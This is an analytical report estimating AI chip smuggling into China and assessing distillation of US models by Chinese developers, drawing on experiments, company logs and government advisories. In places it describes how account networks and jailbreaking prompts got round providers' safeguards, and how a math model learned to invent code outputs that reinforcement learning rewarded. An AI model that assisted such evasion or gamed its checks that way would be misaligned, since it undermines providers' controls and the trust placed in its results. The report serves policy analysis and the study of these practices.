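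The estimate depends mostly on p, the share of diversion that investigators detect. The same cases imply a total of about 190,000 if p is 80 per cent and about 1.5 million if it is 10 per cent. Nobody has measured p for chips. Epoch AI based its middle value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where the detection rates were 25 and 33 per cent. It chose a higher rate than researchers find for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can also reveal earlier shipments.

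The resale calculation multiplies the number of dealers by their average sales and adds chips that end users import without a dealer. For 2024, typical values from Epoch AI's ranges are about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in all. If dealers handle 82 per cent of the trade, the total is about 146,000. Epoch AI's final estimate for that year, which also uses the diversion evidence, has a median of 169,000 chips. The main uncertainty is sales per dealer, which could range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

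Through the end of 2025, the resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI averaged the two models, giving more weight to diversion, to get 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than the range from either model. Averaging reduces uncertainty when two estimates err independently, but these share some evidence. Five of the cases appear in both databases, and Super Micro servers were also prominent in the Financial Times investigation behind much of the resale estimate for 2025. The range should therefore probably be somewhat wider.

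ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range. The agreement is weak confirmation, since ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI based part of its resale model on the same work. ChinaTalk also raised its median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000, because of a single indictment, the Super Micro case.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a newer and higher estimate from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. That would be enough power for about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of the server and cooling. The figure dates from December 2026 and may include most of another year of smuggling, so it does not necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's median.

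### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs statistics can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. When one country exports a server to another, both should record it. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

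Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion difference well. A smuggler has to mislead officials in Malaysia, which came under US pressure to stop diversion and in 2025 introduced a permit requirement for shipping US AI chips. But the smuggler can declare the servers truthfully to Chinese customs, because importing them breaks no Chinese law. At the price per unit of compute in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all routes.

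The two sets of records can also differ for innocent reasons. If a company sends a server from Malaysia to China through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. The discrepancy makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more likely, but it does not show that any particular shipment was illegal.

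C4ADS looked for individual shipments instead and found 50, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their total value is less than 0.5 per cent of the Malaysian discrepancy. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so it would have missed a server that a smuggler declared as an electric component.

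### Smuggled chips as a share of China's compute

Epoch AI says that the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Legal purchases and domestic production therefore supplied about 1.2 million. If S is the total smuggled, in H100-equivalents, the smuggled share of the compute inside China is S / (S + 1.2 million).

That formula leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk puts these at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, which would make them the largest single source. Adding them lowers the smuggled share considerably.

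| Smuggled through 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of compute inside China | Share with rented compute included |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 19% | 12% |
| 660,000 (median) | 35% | 23% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 57% | 42% |

The last column is the least certain, because ChinaTalk's range for rented compute runs from 600,000 to 1.8 million. At the median smuggling estimate, the share could be from 18 to 27 per cent. The figure for other supply is also approximate. ChinaTalk's own totals for legal purchases and Chinese production add up to nearly 1.4 million, and using them would lower the 35 per cent in the table to about 33.

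Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones. Nvidia does not service smuggled hardware, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well large clusters would work without that support. Dealers often sell in small lots, and chips spread across dozens of buyers cannot be used together to train one large model.

Covertly procured chips make up a modest share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent, roughly what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 10 per cent of AI compute has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States.

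### Training in other people's data centres

Much of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. The largest entry in ChinaTalk's count is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, used by ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The count also includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba. These data centres can hold newer chips than Chinese companies can legally import.

The delay in sending data over long distances does not seem to prevent Chinese developers from using this compute for large training runs, although it leads ChinaTalk to doubt that they can. Most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same data centre, and the developer needs to deliver the training data only once. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, intending to build models there and take them home.

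Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. Washington can also cut off rented compute more easily than chips already in China. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled within weeks of the November 2026 rule. It thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models.

The rule could also increase smuggling. A company that rented Blackwells openly in October 2026 and could not get a licence would have to use Chinese chips, buy on the grey market or hide behind a front company. The restrictions on the H20 seem to have increased smuggling in 2025, when the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China between April and July.

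### Huawei's chips from TSMC

Some of the compute that analysts count as Chinese-made also came through covert procurement. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, but US rules have barred the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for it since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing.

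The die apparently matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the US government, which put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Huawei said it had not had chips made at TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. All three statements are hard to reconcile with TechInsights' finding, unless someone else passed the dies to Huawei.

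This method differs from server smuggling because the front company orders a custom design, not a finished product. TSMC had the design files and might have noticed how closely they resembled Huawei's chip. The US government began investigating TSMC's role, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more. BIS now requires manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the designer is an approved or authorised company. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways round that presumption.

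Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that, according to government sources, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and Huawei had all of them. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, so two million could make up to a million chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, a million chips would equal about 770,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. The real contribution would be smaller, because some chips fail during assembly and Huawei may not have used all the dies by the end of 2025.

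Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk lists as domestic production. CNAS notes that China's SMIC also manufactured Ascend chips, so TSMC did not make them all. But if TSMC made even half of Huawei's total, those covertly obtained chips and smuggled chips would together supply about 54 per cent of the compute inside China at the median smuggling estimate, compared with 35 per cent for smuggled chips alone.

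### The allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. After R1 became famous in January 2025, some American executives and analysts claimed the company had far more chips, possibly including restricted ones. Both claims can be true, because DeepSeek's figure covers the chips used for one training run, not all the chips it owned.

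In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade US export controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Blackwells. Intermediaries had supposedly installed them in data centres in countries where the chips were legal, waited for inspectors to approve the sites, then taken the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea farfetched, but promised to follow up any tips. Two months later, another US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia,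 but would not say how the government got this information.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, since evidence of it encourages tighter controls. The officials were anonymous and published no documents. The Super Micro charges make Nvidia's dismissal less persuasive, because prosecutors describe a scheme that also relied on deceiving inspectors. However, the charges do not show that any servers in that scheme went to DeepSeek.

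Researchers have since looked for evidence in the models themselves, and Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that they found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models. If the researchers are right, the developers had access to chips they could not legally import. But the traces do not show where the chips were, and Outlook India mentions overseas data centres as a possible explanation. Before November 2026, a developer could generally have rented Blackwells there without breaking US law.

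## Experiments: how much a model gains from training on another model's outputs

A developer that can't get enough chips can still benefit from someone else's by buying answers from a stronger model and training on them. In this practice, called distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. Researchers can test distillation under controlled conditions, which is rarely possible with espionage or smuggling. In their tests, the effect on the student ranges from a very large gain to a slight loss.

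### How distillation works

The developer collects prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as difficult programming problems. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It then discards wrong or badly written answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model. In this case, the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

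Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems itself, a program checks the results, and training makes the kinds of answers that succeed more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek went through three cycles of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using each improved model to write better training data for the next cycle.

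The amount of data can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a large model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. A developer that has saved such answers can reuse them without paying for them again.

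Developers distil their own models to compress large models into small ones and to merge several specialised models into one, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). In July 2026 Chinese officials defended distillation to US counterparts as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

### What an outside customer receives

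Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose a teacher model gives "seven" 70 per cent, "eight" 25 per cent and all other tokens together 5 per cent. A student model trained on these probabilities learns that "eight" was a reasonable guess, while one trained only on the finished text usually just learns "seven".

In the original form of distillation, the student tries to match all the probabilities by minimising

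D = Σ p_T(x) · ln[p_T(x) / p_S(x)]

where p_T(x) and p_S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an output x. D is zero when the two agree. A developer that has only text minimises the average of −ln p_S(x) over the answers it collected. Javaheri and colleagues prove that this pushes the student in the same direction on average. The signal is noisier, so the developer needs more answers to get the same information.

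Outside customers usually see only a model's text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers used to show token probabilities but have since restricted them. Some also summarise the model's reasoning instead of showing it in full. Anyone who downloads an open model can see both the probabilities and the full reasoning, so a weaker open model may be a more convenient teacher than a stronger closed one.

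### DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen students

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says distillation can transfer skills to a smaller model "with minimal performance loss". The best-known experiment supports this for some skills and some sizes of student model. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several Qwen models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples (roughly 4 billion tokens) from its R1 model.

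Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares models' scores on three tests. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
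| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 91 per cent of R1's AIME score and 97 per cent of its MATH score. It was much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for each token. The smallest student kept 86 per cent of the MATH score but only 36 per cent of the AIME score.

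The losses on GPQA are larger than they look, because each question has four options and guessing gets 25 per cent right. The largest student kept 80 per cent of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept 19 per cent. Small models can store fewer facts, which probably hurts them more on science questions than on routine algebra.

The table shows how close the students came to R1 but not how much they gained, because it omits their scores before distillation. In a separate experiment with other teachers, Javaheri and colleagues measured students' scores before and after distillation. Averaged over three mathematics tests, Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters gained 12, 27, 7 and 10 points. The larger students scored higher after distillation, but they had also started higher, and the gains did not rise or fall steadily with size.

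Sources disagree about what DeepSeek's student models were trained on. Epoch AI says in a note that they had R1's full probabilities, while Javaheri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's work as an example of fine-tuning on written answers. The second account fits the 800,000 saved examples better. If it is right, text alone was enough to train the students, though that text included R1's full reasoning.

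### From style to skill

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but gained little of its accuracy. The models improved on tasks like those in the training examples and very little on others. Since then, developers have been able to train on the outputs of models that write out long chains of reasoning, and have concentrated on problems whose answers a program can check.

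Training on another model's reasoning can raise scores much more than training on questions and answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta initially scored 0.8 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.4 per cent, while training on reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT models raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. The difference was smaller on the harder MATH test, where questions and answers raised the score from 1 to 11 per cent and reasoning raised it to between 12 and 16 per cent.

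Much of the jump on GSM8K probably came from ability the model already had. In the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a teacher raised the same Llama model's score from 0.8 to 40.7 per cent. It seems the model could already do much of the arithmetic but needed training in setting out a solution.

Other studies suggest that the gains are often narrow. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student that learned from the text of GPT-5.2's answers gained between 21 and 41 points on four mathematics competitions, but less than one point on GPQA and less than two on tests of health advice and instruction following. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that students improved consistently on 11 of 15 reasoning tasks in one comparison. On the other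 four, distillation did little or made at least one student worse. The 2023 finding therefore still holds in part. Distillation can now transfer a real skill, but a student may learn little outside the area its examples cover.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a teacher

Javaheri and colleagues also tested whether a developer gains more from using a teacher model or from letting its own model practise. They used the same questions for both methods. For most students, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests for the five models on which they had the resources to combine the methods.

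| Student | Before | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for all five models, and for seven of the eight in the full comparison. The exception was a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which tended to write Python code and then invent its output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit because the invented output was often right. Training on the teacher's examples replaced the habit with ordinary reasoning.

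Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best, but it beat reinforcement learning alone by 1.3 points or less for the Qwen models, compared with 6 to 7 points for Llama and Gemma. The Qwen models may have had less left to learn from a teacher in their own family. The comparison also doesn't account for computing power. The students saw only one teacher answer per question, whereas reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts, so distillation alone may still be the better choice for a developer with few chips.

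The two methods complement each other because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes gets right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2 per cent, the model has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and training can reward those successes to make them more common, but it has none to reward if p is zero. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation was better at raising the chance of success over many attempts, while reinforcement learning was better at making a single attempt reliable.

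A student can also learn from a teacher without copying its answers. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method for long tasks in which the student consults an adviser during training and then learns from its own attempts. Tested without the adviser, the student succeeded on 59.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 55.4 per cent for one that imitated the consulted answers. The method needs access to the adviser throughout training, and a developer that has to hide its identity would find this harder than collecting data once.

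### The sceptical case

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, is one of the best-known sceptics. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he accepts that a developer entering a new area can gain a lot from a stronger model's answers, but argues that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of its cost comes from generating attempts, which must come from the model being trained, so a developer cannot buy them from a rival. He adds that answers from a good teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

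In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. He says developers use a teacher model's answers mostly at the start, and their own model then needs much more work to become competitive. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that good prompts can be harder to get than good answers.

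DeepSeek showed that a reasoning model can be trained without a teacher model when it trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, though the result was less polished. A developer that lost access to American models could also train on the best of its own model's answers, or pay experts to write solutions, as US companies do. Both methods would be slower or more expensive, but the developer could still make progress. It is harder to design varied practice tasks and to check answers in ways the model cannot exploit, and buying answers does not solve these problems.

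These arguments are convincing on whether a Chinese developer could manage without an American teacher, but weaker on how much it gains from having one. Even if reinforcement learning accounts for most of a model's progress, a few purchased examples can still save weeks of work at the start. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, think distillation plausibly has a significant influence on Chinese models. A US official quoted by AsiaOne called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor among several.

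### A student that beat its alleged teacher

In April 2026, a White House memorandum stated that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, offered GLM 5.1 as a counter-example. Its developer, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had allegedly distilled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

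Lebovic asked GLM 5.1 and Opus 4.6 to find and exploit ten security flaws that his team had discovered, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so neither model could have memorised them. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6. The memorandum's description fits the previous generation better, since the large Qwen 3.5 model scored well on public tests but did badly on Lebovic's.

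Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models in general, and Lebovic says the test does not represent their full range. Two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also beat GLM 5.1. But the result illustrates that a teacher's ability need not limit its student's. Reinforcement learning can reward a student for solutions the teacher never found. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus.

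The GLM 5.1 case is evidence about distillation only if the allegation is true. Even then, Zhipu's own training could have contributed more to the model's success than the answers from Anthropic's models did.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI has tried to express the benefit of distillation as a saving in compute. It says the leading US developers have roughly ten times as much compute as many Chinese ones. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could narrow such a gap several-fold but probably not close it.

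The evidence for this is uneven. The Qwen students reached their GPQA scores with several times less compute in pre-training (a model's initial training) than they would otherwise have needed. They reached their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less, which suggests that they had become unusually good at that kind of problem. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time, but mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on knowledge.

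These examples measure different things, since Olmo 3 needed less data and the mini models needed fewer parameters. Neither reduction converts precisely into compute. Epoch AI's "several-fold" estimate is best read as an informed guess about the order of magnitude.

The saving also applies to only part of a developer's budget. If distillation made all of a company's compute go four times as far, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. But MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If final training takes a quarter of the budget and distillation cuts its cost by three-quarters, total spending falls by only about a fifth, unless distillation makes the experiments cheaper too.

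Collecting enough data does not seem to be the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that one alleged campaign against Anthropic could have produced 100 billion tokens, compared with the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to train its student models. Lambert thinks such quantities could meaningfully improve a model, and compares them with the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

### Whether providers can reduce the gain

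A provider can make its model's outputs less useful for training other models. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), rewriting the teacher model's reasoning before student models were trained on it cut their accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent. Libon and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on how capable researchers assume the opponent to be. Javaheri and colleagues found that the effect of some defences largely disappeared after the student underwent reinforcement learning.

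Stronger protection usually makes a model less useful to ordinary customers, because the explanations they learn from are also useful for training other models. A provider can avoid this trade-off by keeping its best model for itself or selected customers, but it then loses sales.

### From laboratory students to a real developer

Most of these student models are tiny by current standards. Javaheri and colleagues could not afford reinforcement learning on models with more than 3 billion parameters, and they tested only mathematics. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, and much of their use is in long programming tasks. A larger student can learn more from a teacher, but it also starts with more ability, so the gain could be larger or smaller than in these experiments.

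Experiments usually compare training with one teacher to training with none, but a developer can choose among several teachers. If a Chinese company lost access to Claude, it could use an open model, an earlier version of its own model or human experts. The value of Claude's answers is therefore how much better they make the company's model than the next best source would. That difference could be small in mathematics, which has many good teachers, and large in a new field where one US company is far ahead.

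Short experiments also don't show how distillation affects a developer over several years. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on it could stifle original work, much as access to stolen designs seems to have discouraged research in East Germany. But a company might use the time it saved to try its own ideas.

SCSP, a Washington think tank, is worried about distillation, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* concedes that benchmark data alone cannot separate China's own progress from the gains due to distillation. The most direct test would be to train a full-size model twice, with and without answers from American models, and no Chinese developer has published such a comparison.

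## Company logs and government advisories: distillation campaigns against US models

Experiments show what distillation could do for a Chinese developer, but not which developers have distilled American models. American companies have the best evidence of that because they record who sends prompts to their models and when. In 2026 several of them accused Chinese developers by name, and the US government took up the accusation.

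### What Anthropic found in its logs

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says the three developers got round this through resellers, who run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes.

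| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What tied them to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe wording | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, computer vision, control of a computer | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
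| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and produce safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents. A developer can use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic thinks the safe alternatives were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored topics.

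DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. Its 150,000 exchanges equal less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its Qwen student models. MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges. If each of its 13 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 13 billion tokens, more than three times as much text as DeepSeek's student models needed.

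Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The switch fits an effort to collect the best available answers, but a team using Claude for everyday programming might also move to a better model on the day it came out.

### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI had made its own accusation 11 days earlier, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. The News International quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to automatically obtain outputs for distillation. OpenAI also said that users of accounts linked to these employees had developed ways to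 get round its restrictions, including third-party services that hide where a request comes from.

That same month, Google's threat intelligence group reported that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to make it reveal its full reasoning. Google said that such attempts came from companies and researchers around the world. In written testimony for a House hearing in April, the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood listed Google with Anthropic and xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese developers of distillation. Google's report is weaker evidence of Chinese distillation than Anthropic's, because it did not name a Chinese developer as the source of the prompts.

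### How much company logs can prove

Company logs provide direct evidence that smuggling investigations seldom have. Anthropic recorded each prompt as it arrived. The 24,000 accounts sent fewer than 700 prompts each on average, well within what a busy customer might send, so they looked harmless individually. The pattern appeared only when Anthropic compared accounts and found many of them sending variations of the same prompt, sharing payment methods and operating in sync. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies had seen the same people behave the same way on their platforms.

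However, outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic published totals and an approximation of the prompts but not the records. Anthropic also benefits from the accusation, because it competes with these developers and wants the US government to restrict their access to chips. In its February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that it was still making that argument in July. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the campaigns, since other companies could contradict it. Its interests are more likely to have influenced which traffic it counted as distillation.

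It is difficult to decide which exchanges to count as distillation. Many programmers in China use Claude through resellers for ordinary work, and Anthropic says that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. US agencies later reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software, which also breaks Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation. Some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have been such work.

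Anthropic's logs also don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the company's servers, so they cannot show whether a developer trained on it, threw it away or already had something better. Chinese documents fill part of this gap. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 papers, patents, recruitment notices and other records that describe how Chinese organisations use American models' outputs. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents by military researchers who had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. These documents show that the practice is real and fairly open. They contain much less about how the leading companies trained their best models, which those companies have strong reasons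 not to publish.

### The White House memorandum and the joint advisory

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, sent US government departments a memorandum on distillation. His main accusation, quoted by Asia Times, was that foreign entities based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to "systematically extract capabilities" from American models. He also accused them of jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with US companies and to look for ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. The memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to The Next Web.

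An analysis of the dispute from Fudan University in China cites a cable, seen by Reuters, in which the State Department told American diplomats around the world to raise the complaint with other governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The US government's most detailed statement came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies say the six have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They say the companies gained access through ordinary developer accounts, cloud platforms, shared subscriptions and a grey market of resellers.

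The advisory goes further than Anthropic did. Anthropic wrote that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, while the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. The agencies also say the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation.

### Testing the advisory's claims

The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Scale alone cannot establish this. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. Fine-tuning uses much less text, and 10 billion tokens could easily be most of the fine-tuning data. Whether that makes distillation the "core" depends on how much fine-tuning adds compared with the rest of development. The agencies also say that distillation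 makes development significantly quicker and cheaper, but give no figure for either.

People who study the models disagree with the agencies. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes a Z.AI model that beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks, and calls its progress "really not a distillation story". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the Select Committee on China, took a position closer to the agencies' in a November report, which found that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

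The claim about the Chinese government is easier to accept but less significant than it may seem. In US intelligence writing, "likely" usually means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Chinese officials almost certainly knew of Anthropic's accusations once it had published them in February. It would matter more if the government had known about the campaigns in 2024 or had ordered them, but the advisory offers no public evidence of either.

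The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek used contains a clear mistake. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed.

| When the American model came out | Models on the list |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" |
| February to July 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and probably "GPT-4 Nano" |
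| August and September 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

OpenAI has never released models called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025). Even if so, only three of the 12 models could have helped to train the original R1, and three others did not exist until after mid-2025.

Part of this has an innocent explanation, because DeepSeek reused both names. It released an improved R1 in May 2025, V3.1 that August and V3.2 at the end of the year. If the agencies meant the whole V3 series, every model on the list could have contributed to some version of it, although "mid-2025" would still be wrong. The agencies seem to have done something similar with MiniMax. They say that it used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro only in November, so they may mean M2's successor.

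The mistake seriously weakens the advisory's account of how DeepSeek made its breakthrough. The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure is for the December 2024 version, and data from at least nine of the 12 American models cannot have been used to train it. The mistake does not rule out that DeepSeek distilled American models. The agencies may have accurate records of which models DeepSeek used in 2025 but have carelessly matched them to the wrong DeepSeek products. The mistake also does not affect Anthropic's count, which does not rely on the advisory.

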